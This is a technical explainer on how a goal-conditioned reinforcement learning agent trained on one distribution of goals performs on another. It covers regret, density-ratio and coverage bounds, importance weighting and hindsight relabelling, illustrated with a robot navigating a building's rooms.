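# When an agent trained on some goals performs well on others: coverage, density ratios, smoothness and the choice of training goals

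## Training goals, target goals and regret

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by letting it act, scoring the outcome and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent for many tasks by giving it a goal along with its view of the current situation. The rule that maps a situation and a goal to an action is a goal-conditioned policy. The goals people later use the policy for usually come in different proportions from the training goals, and some may never have come up in training. The problem is to determine when good performance on the training goals carries over to these later goals.

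Take a robot in a building with 100 rooms. Every run starts at the charging dock. Someone names a room, and the robot has a fixed time to get there. The run scores 1 if the robot reaches the room in time and 0 otherwise.

### Training on sampled goals

The designer first picks a training distribution p, which sets how often each goal occurs in training. The training program then repeatedly draws a goal g from p, lets the policy act for up to H steps, grades the attempt and adjusts the policy. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) ran this loop on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box to a target position, with a penalty for every step the box was not there. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) used a version of the survival game Craftax and drew goals uniformly from a list of 512,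 such as "collect one piece of wood" and "reach dungeon level 5".

The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards. If each of the H steps pays between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and H. The robot has only one reward to earn, so its return is at most 1. (Some researchers let attempts run on indefinitely and shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ per step; 1/(1−γ) then takes the place of H.) The value V(π, g) is the expected return of policy π when the goal is g. Training tries to raise the average

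J_p(π) = Σ p(g) · V(π, g),

where the sum runs over all goals. The people who use the agent care about a different average,

J_q(π) = Σ q(g) · V(π, g),

in which the target distribution q gives the frequency of each goal in the use that matters. Only the weights differ between the two sums. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* makes the point in an appendix: the 2026 paper notes that the choice of goal distribution leaves the value of each single goal untouched. Once training has ended, then, p has no further influence on the robot. It matters only through what the policy learned, or failed to learn, about each room.

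Most attempts at a hard goal fail, and an agent learns little from a failure when the reward records only success or failure. Hindsight relabelling replaces the goal of a recorded attempt with the one the agent reached, so a run meant for Room 40 that ended in Room 12 becomes a successful run to Room 12. This is valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them.

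In a test problem where the agent had to flip n switches into a given pattern, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard learner could handle up to 13 switches without relabelling and up to 50 with it. But relabelling also changes the training distribution, because the policy learns partly from states it happened to reach. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019) warn in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* that these states may be far from the goals we want it to reach.

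### Why nobody may know the target distribution

If the designer knew q and could sample from it, the obvious choice would be to train on it, but often that is impossible. Some goals are rare. The building may need the robot in the generator room only once in five years. Other goals are hard to grade. One sensor can check that the robot reached a room, but checking that it tidied the room may take a person. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention earlier work on stacking one toy brick on another that needed a scoring formula with five carefully weighted terms. They add that nobody can write such a formula without knowing what acceptable behaviour looks like.

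Some goals do not exist yet during training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as one where the agent must handle later tasks without further training, and where the distribution of those tasks is unknown while it trains. A change of job is enough to produce a new distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot and a medical delivery robot, which meet different conditions in the same hospital.

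The designer does not fully control p either. In the Craftax experiments, Matthews and colleagues gave the agent only goals that it had already reached at least once, to avoid wasting attempts on impossible ones. A goal that the agent never happens to reach is therefore never set as a task.

### Regret

Raw return is a poor measure of whether a skill has carried over, because some goals are harder than others. Suppose Room 87 is reachable only by a lift that is out of order 40% of the time, so the best possible policy succeeds there 60% of the time. A robot that reaches Room 87 on 60% of runs and Room 12, just across the hall, on 90% already does as well as possible on Room 87. It is making avoidable mistakes on the way to Room 12, even though its success rate there is higher.

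Regret corrects for this. Write V*(g) for the highest value that any policy can achieve on goal g. The regret of π on g is

Reg(π, g) = V*(g) − V(π, g).

It is never negative, since no policy beats the best one, and it is at most H (at most 1 for the robot). The regret is 0 in Room 87 and 0.1 in Room 12, if a perfect robot always reaches Room 12. Averaging over the target goals and rearranging gives

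J_q(π) = Σ q(g) · V*(g) − Σ q(g) · Reg(π, g).

The first sum measures how hard the target goals are, which training cannot change. The second is the part that better training could have avoided. A guarantee about raw return would require forecasting how hard unseen goals will be, whereas a guarantee about regret does not. However, low regret does not imply success, because a robot that achieves nothing has zero regret if every target goal is impossible.

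*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the confusion caused by comparing raw scores. Researchers often report a generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. A model that guesses at random in both training and testing has a gap of zero. A model that has lost some of its skill may also have a gap of zero if the test is easier than the training was.

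*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which the two measures lead to different choices. Someone must guess either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. The data come either from a source that always yields 0.1 or from a fair coin that yields 0 or 1.

| Guess | Error, constant source | Error, coin | Worst error | Worst regret |
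|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The guess 0.6 has a smaller worst error than 0.3. But 0.25 of the error on the coin is noise that no guess can remove. This noise makes the coin the worst case for both guesses, so the worst error doesn't reflect how much they differ on the constant source. Regret compares each guess with the better one on the same source. By that measure 0.3 is better, and it is closer to the two true means of 0.1 and 0.5 taken together.

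Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimising the worst regret leads to a poor choice. Three candidates have errors of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 on one source, and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Minimising the worst regret narrowly selects the second candidate, although the third is far better on the second source and hardly worse on the first. This happens because regret compares each candidate with the best one on each source, and no single candidate can match the best on both. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the goal as an input and can behave differently for each one. A flexible enough policy can therefore be the best for every goal at once. A network of limited size has to share its capacity among the goals, so the objection still applies to some extent.

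In practice, V*(g) is usually unknown. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how far the trained policy falls short of an expert policy on the target goals.

### A new mix of goals, a new environment, a wrong grade

An agent that did well in training may perform poorly in use because people give it different goals, because the environment behaves differently, or because the grading was wrong. These causes are easy to confuse, partly because the field uses the same notation for changes of goal and changes of environment. In the framework that *Explore-Go* (2024) uses, a "task" may set the reward, as when a robot gets a new goal, or the dynamics, as when engineers move a controller from a simulator to a physical machine.

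The sum Σ q(g) · V(π, g) distinguishes these cases. If the staff start sending the robot to the laboratory more often than to the canteen, the weights q(g) change but the values V(π, g) do not. If someone waxes the floors and the wheels slip, the values change, and the robot can perform worse even with the same requests as in training. If a faulty sensor credited the robot with reaching Room 14 whenever it entered Room 41, the values measured in training were not the intended ones, and the robot can have zero measured regret yet fail every request for Room 14.

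Here the mix of goals changes, while the environment's behaviour and the grading stay fixed. An agent can still learn the wrong thing when the grading is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a flawed specification from an agent that competently pursues an unintended goal under a correct specification. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) treats the second problem as a change of mix, where cases that expose the unintended (proxy) goal are rare in training and common in use.

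Even when the dynamics are fixed, the agent may not know them everywhere. *AnyGoal* (2026) examines world models, which are learned predictors of what will happen next, when only the goals change and the physics stays the same. The new goals lead through combinations of states and actions that were scarce in the training data. For example, the robot may have to take an unfamiliar corridor to reach a new room. Two predictors that agree on all of the training data may disagree about these scarce combinations.

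### The parallel with covariate shift

The closest relative of this problem in statistics is covariate shift. The term goes back to Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which has sample surveys as a leading case. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, define it as a situation where the distribution of inputs differs between training and test, but the distribution of outputs for any given input stays the same. For example, a pollster who reaches too many pensioners has the wrong mix of ages, but the relation between age and opinion may still be the same as in the whole population.

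Yang and colleagues apply the idea to agents. The input is a situation and a goal, the output is an action, and the right action for each input does not change. For example, the best route to Room 73 is the same whether people ask for that room daily or once a year. Slippery floors and miswired sensors, by contrast, can change which action is best, or which action earns the reward, for the same input. Statisticians call such a change concept shift.

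Sugiyama and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a shift in inputs harms ordinary fitting only when the model is too simple to express the true relation. A robot that stored a separate route for each room and practised every room without end would master all 100, whatever their proportions in p. Real training is finite, though, and very flexible models fitted to limited data give erratic results.

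The reassurance also requires that every input have some chance of appearing in training. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that when some inputs have no chance of appearing, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value, because the training data don't determine the right answers for those inputs. For example, there is still a best route to a room that never came up in training, but the training runs alone don't reveal it.

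The parallel with polling is limited because a robot's earlier moves affect which situations it meets later, whereas one answer to a poll doesn't affect who is asked next. One wrong turn can therefore put the robot somewhere it has never practised.

### What a 99% average leaves open

Suppose the lift works and a perfect robot could reach every room every time, so regret equals the failure rate. The designer trains on all 100 rooms equally, and the robot succeeds on 99% of runs. The failure rates of the 100 rooms therefore add up to 1. This total may be spread evenly across the rooms or come entirely from one room. The table compares three robots with the same training average, first on Room 73 alone and then on a target distribution in which 40% of requests name Room 73 and the rest are split equally among the other 99 rooms.

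| Where the failures are | Training average | Room 73 | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every room fails 1% of the time | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Ten rooms, among them Room 73, fail 10% of the time | 99% | 90% | 95.5% |
| Room 73 always fails | 99% | 0% | 60% |

The average of 99% is compatible with any success rate in Room 73 from 0% to 100%. A designer who keeps a separate tally for each room will notice one that fails every time, but the tally helps less with rare goals. If a goal comes up once in 10,000 draws, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never including it.

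Results were also uneven in Craftax, where Matthews and colleagues tested a method that updates its estimates for all 512 goals after every step. On average, it succeeded much more often than the standard methods, and it made progress on many hard goals, but it often did worse than they did on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues suggest this was probably because the network had to spread its computation over all the goals.

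How well an agent performs on new goals depends on the learning method and the quality of the demonstrations, as well as on the training goals. Yang and colleagues trained agents to move a point around a plane, with training goals mainly on the upper half of a circle, and then tested them on the whole circle and on one twice as wide. The best policy was simply to step straight towards the goal. Agents trained by plain imitation of clean expert demonstrations also succeeded on the lower half, while those trained with a method designed to be pessimistic about actions outside its data stayed in the upper half. With noisy demonstrations, imitation could fail too.

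Something else must connect the rooms people will ask for to the rooms in the training record. The most direct link is overlap, which means that training includes every room people will ask for and that no room's density ratio is too large. The density ratio is how many times more common a room is in use than in training. If some rooms are missing from training, smoothness may help, if a robot that can reach Room 72 will always do nearly as well next door. Routes to distant rooms may still share parts, such as a corridor or a lift, that the robot has mastered on other errands. A designer who cannot learn the target distribution can still choose training goals that limit how badly the robot does, whichever rooms people ask for.

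## Support overlap and density ratios

Support overlap means that every goal that can occur in the target also has positive probability in training. The condition runs in one direction only, so training may include rooms that nobody will ever ask for. When it holds, the density ratio

w(g) = q(g) / p(g)

is a finite number for every target goal. Its average over the training goals is always 1, because Σ p(g) · q(g)/p(g) = Σ q(g) = 1. High ratios on some goals therefore go with ratios below 1 on others.

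### The bound and its proof

Write ε for the training regret, Σ p(g) · Reg(π, g), and W for the largest density ratio. Then

Σ q(g) · Reg(π, g) = Σ p(g) · w(g) · Reg(π, g) ≤ W · Σ p(g) · Reg(π, g) = W · ε.

Target regret is at most the largest ratio times training regret. The first step replaces q(g) with p(g) · w(g), which support overlap permits. The second replaces each w(g) with W. This step requires regret to be non-negative, because multiplying a negative regret by a larger number would make it smaller.

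The bound can fail for a measure that takes negative values, such as the performance gap between a policy and an expert it sometimes beats. Suppose the robot does 20 points better than a human driver in half the rooms and 20 points worse in the other half. With equal training weights, the average gap is zero. If people then ask only for the rooms where the robot does worse, W is 2 and the formula gives 2 × 0 = 0, but the true gap is 20 points. Raw return is non-negative, but the same steps give J_q ≤ W · J_p, which is an upper bound on success and doesn't guarantee any minimum level.

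*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) applies the same argument to squared prediction error, which also cannot be negative. The argument does not depend on the learning algorithm, the size of the network or the number of goals.

No multiplier smaller than W would be valid for every policy. Let g* be the goal with the largest ratio, and take a policy that is perfect on all other goals and has regret r on g*. Its training regret is p(g*) · r, and its target regret is q(g*) · r, which is W times as much. Since r cannot exceed H, the target regret can reach W times the training regret only while the training regret is at most p(g*) · H. Any further regret has to fall on goals with lower ratios, where each unit of training regret adds less target regret.

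Training tends to concentrate failures on the goals with the highest ratios, as in this worst case. A policy gets the least practice on goals that are rare in training, and such a goal has a high ratio even if it makes up only a modest share of the requests.

### The cellar rooms

Suppose the cellar rooms together make up 1% of the training goals and 50% of the target goals, and their proportions relative to one another are the same in both. Each cellar room then has a ratio of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and every other room has a ratio of 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. As before, regret equals the failure rate. If the robot fails on 1% of training runs, the bound allows a target failure rate of up to 50 × 1% = 50%.

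The robot reaches that figure if it fails on every cellar goal and on no others. Cellar runs are exactly 1% of training, so they account for all of the training failures, but they are half of what people ask for. Other robots with the same training average do much better on these requests.

| Failure in the cellar | Failure elsewhere | Training failure | Target failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% | 50% |
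| 20% | 0.81% | 1% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0% | 1.01% | 1% | 0.5% |

If a designer knows only the training average and the largest ratio, guaranteeing at most 1% failure in the target requires a training failure rate of 0.02% or less. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 training runs in a row without a failure. Testing the cellar separately takes far fewer runs. About 300 successful cellar runs in a row, and another 300 elsewhere, support a failure rate below 1% in each group at the same confidence, and hence in any mix of the two. This works only if the designer already suspects that the cellar is where the two distributions differ.

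### When the largest ratio is uninformative

Suppose instead that the cellar's density ratio is unremarkable, but a vault makes up one in a million training goals and one in a thousand requests, a ratio of 1,000. If the agent fails on 1% of training goals, the bound on its target failure rate is 1,000%, which is uninformative, even though the vault can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the actual rate.

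The truncated bound deals with this by choosing a threshold M and splitting the goals. Those with w(g) ≤ M contribute at most M · ε between them, by the same proof as before. Those above the threshold have a regret of at most H each, so

target regret ≤ M · ε + H · (target probability that w exceeds M).

For the vault, M = 1 gives 1% + 0.1% = 1.1%. The truncated bound still holds when training omits some target goals, because their ratios can be treated as infinite and therefore above every threshold. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) has a bound with a similar structure, in which a separate term covers the part of the target that lies outside the training support. That term is zero when the supports coincide.

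Another option is to add a penalty for the difference between the distributions instead of multiplying by a ratio:

Σ q(g) · Reg(π, g) = ε + Σ (q(g) − p(g)) · Reg(π, g) ≤ ε + H · TV(p, q).

Here TV is the total-variation distance, the sum of q(g) − p(g) over the goals that are more common in the target. It is 0.49 for the cellar, so this bound also gives 1% + 49% = 50%. If the robot improves and its training failure falls to 0.1%, the density-ratio bound falls to 5%, but the total-variation bound only falls to 49.1%, and further training cannot bring it below 49%. The total-variation bound is useful when the two distributions are close overall but a few goals have very high ratios or are missing from training.

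The remaining variant replaces the largest ratio with an average. Let ρ = Σ p(g) · w(g)² be the second moment of the ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two factors, gives

Σ p · w · Reg ≤ √(Σ p · w²) · √(Σ p · Reg²) ≤ √(ρ · H · ε).

The last step uses Reg² ≤ H · Reg, which holds because Reg ≤ H. The quantity ρ − 1 is the variance of the ratio over training goals, usually called the chi-square divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

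Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, point out that ρ never exceeds W and can be finite when W is infinite. In their example, both distributions are normal with the same mean, but the variance is 1 in the target and 0.9 in training. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, but training data are rare enough there that its second moment stays finite. The drawback of the bound using ρ is that it scales with the square root of training regret, so halving the bound requires cutting training regret to a quarter.

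| Bound on target failure | Cellar, 1% training failure | Cellar, 0.1% training failure | Vault, 1% training failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 50% | 5% | no information |
| Second moment | 50.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| Truncated, best M | 50% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Total variation | 50% | 49.1% | 1.1% |

The largest-ratio bound is tighter than the second-moment bound whenever ε is below ρ · H/W², which happens when the policy is already very good. The truncated bound does well in every column, but it requires knowing how the ratios are spread over the goals, whereas the second-moment bound requires only ρ. With a well-chosen M, the truncated bound is never more than twice the second-moment bound, because the target probability that w exceeds M is at most ρ/M, and setting M = √(ρ · H/ε) makes each of the truncated bound's two terms at most √(ρ · H · ε).

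These bounds are more closely related than they look. For any M,

target regret ≤ M · ε + H · Σ max(q(g) − M · p(g), 0).

Setting M = W makes the sum zero and leaves the density-ratio bound, while M = 1 gives the total-variation bound. With the best M, the right-hand side equals the true worst case for a given ε. One can find that worst case directly by assigning regret H to goals in decreasing order of ratio until the training regret is used up.

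### Goals missing from training

If p(g) = 0 for some goal that people request, regret on that goal has no weight in the training average, so a policy can have zero training regret and still have regret H on that goal. If 3% of requests are for such goals, target regret can reach 0.03 · H even when training regret is zero. The truncated and total-variation bounds both equal 0.03 · H in that case if the other goals have the same relative proportions as in training.

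A better learning algorithm would not help unless something links the missing goal to the others. Suppose training never used the instruction "go to the archive", and any of 20 rooms could be the archive. These 20 cases differ only in what the instruction means. The building, the robot's wheels and the training record are the same, so the robot will behave the same way in every case. If it has time to try only one room, it succeeds on average in at most one case in 20. Its regret is therefore at least 95% for at least one location of the archive, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of candidate rooms grows.

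Overlap can fail by design, as in the Craftax experiments, where goals that the agent had never reached had zero probability of being set. A goal with nonzero probability can still be so rare that it will probably never come up in a finite training run, and a very large density ratio is a sign of this problem. Even when the goals do overlap, the recorded data may lack the situations and behaviours that a target goal requires.

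### Importance weighting

A designer who can send the robot to the cellar and grade the attempts should simply do so more often. Importance weighting is for cases where the graded attempts come from p, but the designer knows q or has a sample from it. For example, the building manager may have a month's log of requests, with no record of how the robot would have done on them. The method relies on the identity from the proof above, applied to any quantity f:

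Σ p(g) · w(g) · f(g) = Σ q(g) · f(g).

Multiplying each training run's grade by w(g) and averaging the results therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the target average. The same weights can also be used in the training objective, so that a mistake on a cellar goal counts 50 times as much as it would without them.

The estimate is right on average, but it can vary a lot. Among 1,000 training runs, about 10 go to the cellar. One failure there adds 50/1,000, or 5 percentage points, to the estimated target failure rate, while a failure elsewhere adds 0.05 points. If the robot's true failure rate on cellar runs is 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten such runs include no failure, in which case the cellar adds nothing to the estimate.

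The effective sample size describes this loss. For N runs with weights w₁, …, w_N it is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is N when all weights are equal and about 1 when one weight dwarfs the rest. With 10 weights of 50 and 990 weights of 0.505, it is 1,000²/25,252, or about 40, so the 1,000 runs are worth roughly 40 drawn from the target. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that for large N the effective sample size is close to N/ρ, which ties it to the second moment in the regret bound. The paper also proves that, for any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/N when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In the cellar example, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.32 with 1,000 runs and 0.03 with 100,000.

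Effective sample size summarizes only the weights, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that it cannot fully describe the accuracy of an estimate for a particular quantity. The designer can get a good estimate of how often target runs fail outside the cellar, because 990 of the 1,000 runs are relevant. The effective sample size of 40 is a better guide to accuracy when the answer depends on the few heavily weighted runs.

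Weights quickly become more uneven as the number of features in a goal grows. Agapiou and colleagues show that if a goal has d independent features, and the weights for each have second moment ρ₁, the second moment of the overall weights is ρ₁ to the power d. If ρ₁ is 1.5, a mild shift, ten features give a second moment of 58. Twenty give 3,325, so a million weighted runs are equivalent to about 300 unweighted ones. This applies when all the features shift by similar amounts. If the later ones barely shift, the overall second moment can stay moderate however many there are.

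Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, demonstrate this failure by training a classifier on points in a plane, with the training and target distributions both made up of bell curves. When the training data had 0.75 times the spread of the target, weighted learning converged quickly. At 0.3 times the spread, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. The second moment of the weights is finite only if the training spread is more than about 0.71 times the target spread, so the two experiments lie on opposite sides of this limit. In the 0.3 case, a few extreme points receive such large weights that they effectively determine the classifier.

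Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces a bias. In the easier version of their task, Cortes and colleagues found that capping made no difference until it reached the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Large weights can be correct, and capping them then discards information about the target. Grouping weights of similar size and averaging within each group worked better, with the number of groups chosen by cross-validation.

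Ma and colleagues cap the weights at √(n · V²), where n is the number of examples and V² is an upper limit on ρ, so the cap rises and the bias fades as data accumulate. They prove that a smooth curve fitted with these weights achieves the best possible error rate up to logarithmic factors, roughly as if there were n/V² examples from the target. With 10,000 examples, the cap is about 500 in the cellar case, which doesn't change the weights of 50. In the vault case it is about 141, which cuts the vault's weight from 1,000 to about 141.

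### Estimating the ratio

The designer usually knows p, having chosen it, but has to estimate q from a sample of requests. For a short list of rooms, counting is enough. If 500 of 1,000 logged requests are for cellar rooms, those rooms make up about 50% of q. Goals described by coordinates or text rarely repeat exactly, so the designer has to fit a function to the density ratio instead.

Xu and colleagues analyse a method that does this without ever observing a ratio. The aim is a function f that minimises the average of (f − w)² over training goals. Expanding the square gives the average of f², minus twice the average of f · w, plus a constant. By the weighting identity, the average of f · w over training goals equals the average of f over target goals. So it is enough to minimise

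(average of f² over training goals) − 2 · (average of f over target goals),

and both averages come straight from samples. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the ratio has an upper limit. Their result covers ratios without one, as long as very large values are rare enough in training.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate the density ratio indirectly to keep the values small. They first estimate the ratio of the target density to the density of a mixture of the training and target distributions, in which the target has share α. This relative ratio can never exceed 1/α. They then truncate the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary density ratio.

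Converting a relative ratio back to an ordinary one can greatly magnify small errors. With α = 1/2, the cellar's ratio of 50 becomes 1.961 and the vault's ratio of 1,000 becomes 1.998, so an error of 0.04 in the relative ratio can turn one into the other. Truncation limits the effect of such errors. Their guarantee for the final fit also requires the number of ungraded goals, from both distributions, to grow as a power of the number of graded examples. This is practical when logging requests takes little work and grading attempts takes a lot.

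### Whether weights still matter for large networks

As with covariate shift in general, the mix of training examples matters most when a model is too simple to be right everywhere, because weighting the examples then affects where it makes its errors. For a more flexible model, weighting may only add variance. Ma and colleagues prove that when the ratios are at most B and the true relation lies within the class of functions being fitted, an unweighted fit is close to the best possible if its smoothing penalty takes B into account. Even so, in the worst case the shift hurts any method at least as much as dividing the number of examples by B would. Xu and colleagues extend the case for unweighted fitting to some unbounded ratios, and in their simulations the unweighted fit could beat the weighted one even when the weights used the true ratios.

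Large neural networks can often fit every training example, which raised the question of whether importance weights have any effect on them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on cats and dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after enough passes through the data, most of them gave results indistinguishable from those of no weighting. The same happened with a language model fine-tuned to detect paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, when three or four are typical. Penalising large network parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, did not.

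Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain why this happens. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple explanation. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. When a straight line can separate the data, standard training approaches the line with the widest margin on both sides, and copying a point doesn't move that line.

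Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. The usual cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident, so multiplying it by 50 is equivalent to lowering the confidence by log 50, or about 3.9. That difference becomes negligible as confidence grows without limit. If the loss shrinks only as a power of the confidence, multiplying it by 50 rescales the confidence by a fixed factor, and the effect persists. Weighting this kind of loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. In the case they analysed, the best weights in theory were the cubes of the density ratios, not the ratios themselves.

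Stopping early is another way to keep the effect of the weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training reaches the same solution with or without weights, and the weights only change the order of learning.

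A large network can also be wrong in ways that more capacity doesn't fix. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which re-weighting helped high-capacity models whose assumptions did not match the data. Its own method fits a correction to the existing model on re-weighted data, which worked better than retraining from scratch. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when only the last layer of a network is retrained, which leaves too few adjustable parameters to fit everything. There is less evidence about weighting whole tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) re-weighted a model's training tasks towards a uniform mix. This helped slightly under large shifts for one family of task distributions and made practically no difference for another.

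Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that fit all of their data. An agent that still fails on many goals hasn't done so, and weights may affect it for longer. But the agent's designer can also set the cellar goals more often and collect new attempts, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset. Byrd and Lipton found that changing the mix of examples in the training set did alter the network's predictions, and that weighting the loss did not undo the change. If the robot can still practise, changing p is safer than weighting the loss.

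### When nobody has seen a target goal

All of these methods need either q itself or a sample from it. Training runs provide information about p and about how the robot performs on each goal, but not about what people will ask for. A training record of any length is compatible with every q on the training goals, and hence with every set of non-negative ratios that average 1 under p. For example, if training covers 100 rooms equally, the ratio for Room 73 could be anything from 0, if nobody asks for it, to 100, if every request is for that room.

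*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem that extends this point to learning. In the problem it constructs, no input is more than twice as common in the target as in training, yet any learner that ignores the target inputs can fail, however many labelled training examples it has. This is compatible with the density-ratio bound, under which zero training error would imply zero target error, because the learner has to choose from a limited set of rules, none of which is right on all of the training data. Different rules are right for different targets, and the learner can tell which errors are harmless only from a sample of the target.

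A designer in this position can still calculate the worst case. If any mix of the training goals is possible, the largest possible ratio is 1/p(g) for the rarest goal g. For the 100 equally common rooms this is 100, which is why the 99% average success rate did not rule out complete failure in Room 73. A training failure rate of 0.01% would guarantee at most 1% failure for any mix of those rooms.

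## Coverage of goals, of situations and of behaviours

The density ratio depends only on how often each goal comes up. It can equal 1 for every room even if the training data lack something the robot needs, such as any record of the lift. Researchers use "coverage" for three separate conditions, which apply to goals, situations and behaviours.

- Goal coverage is support overlap. If q(g) > 0, then p(g) > 0.
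- Situation coverage applies to recorded data. Write d*(s, a | g) for the occupancy of a good policy pursuing goal g, meaning the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in situation s taking action a. Whenever d*(s, a | g) > 0 for a target goal, the pair (s, a) must also have positive probability in the data.
- Behaviour coverage applies to the policy that training starts from. If this policy succeeds on goal g with probability α(g), and the designer can afford k attempts, then 1 − (1 − α(g))^k, the chance of at least one success, must be close to 1. This requires k to be a few times 1/α(g).

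Coverage of goals, of situations or of behaviours can fail while the other two hold. Suppose people will ask the robot to go to the archive.

| What fails | Training goals | Recorded data | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Never include the archive | Cover the whole route, thanks to errands to the room next door | Copies human drivers, and reaches the archive on 30% of runs |
| Situations | Include the archive | Come from an older robot that never used the lift, which is the only way up | Takes the lift and arrives on 30% of runs |
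| Behaviours | Include the archive | Show every key press at every stage of the six-digit door code, because engineers set up each stage by hand | Presses keys at random, and opens the door once in a million runs |

Without goal coverage, the training average contains no information about the archive. Without situation coverage, a robot that learns only from recordings has no evidence about what the lift does. Without behaviour coverage, a robot that learns by trial and error almost never earns a reward to learn from.

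### How the ratios multiply

The goal stays the same throughout a run, so it can be treated as part of the situation. A robot in the lobby on its way to Room 12 is then in a different state from a robot in the lobby on its way to Room 40. A good policy's share of time in the pair (s, g) is q(g) · d*(s | g) in the target. If μ(s | g) is the share of recorded steps towards g that took place in s, and runs are equally long, the pair's share of the data is p(g) · μ(s | g). Dividing one by the other gives

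[q(g) · d*(s | g)] / [p(g) · μ(s | g)] = [q(g) / p(g)] × [d*(s | g) / μ(s | g)].

The goal's density ratio is one factor, and the ratio over situations given the goal is the other.

Suppose the plant room accounts for 10% of requests but only 2% of training runs, a factor of 5. On runs to the plant room, a good policy spends 20% of its time in the lift, but the recorded runs spent only 1% there, a factor of 20. Time in the lift on the way to the plant room is therefore 2% of the robot's time in use but only 0.02% of the data, or 200 steps in a million, which is a ratio of 100.

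The ratio also depends on actions. If a good policy always presses the "down" button in the lift and the recorded robot pressed it a quarter of the time, including the action multiplies the ratio for that situation and goal by four, to 400.

Setting the plant room as a goal five times as often removes the factor of 5, but the factor of 20 remains if the robot still avoids the lift. Recording ten times as many runs of the same kind raises the number of useful steps from 200 to 2,000 but doesn't change the ratio.

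Multiplying the largest goal ratio by the largest situation ratio gives an upper limit on the combined ratio, which may be too pessimistic. For example, if the goal ratio reaches 20 only for a room that is half as common in use as in training, the combined ratio there is 10.

### What hindsight relabelling does to each factor

Hindsight relabelling changes both factors because it moves whole runs from one goal to another. Suppose the 2% above comes from 20 runs out of 1,000. In two of them the agent reached the plant room and spent 10% of its time in the lift. In the other 18 it never entered the lift, which gives the average of 1%. In another 48 runs, meant for other rooms, the agent ended up in the plant room by mistake and also spent 10% of its time in the lift.

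| | Original goals | Relabelled goals |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the plant room as goal | 20 | 50 |
| Goal factor | 10% / 2% = 5 | 10% / 5% = 2 |
| Situation factor, lift | 20% / 1% = 20 | 20% / 10% = 2 |
| Combined ratio | 100 | 4 |

Relabelling can also make coverage worse. If 3% of the training runs aimed for a locked store and none got in, relabelling every run leaves no data with the store as its goal, and the store's goal factor becomes infinite. Keeping the original goal on half of the data prevents this, since no goal then loses more than half its share. The situation factor can still be infinite, because no run entered the store.

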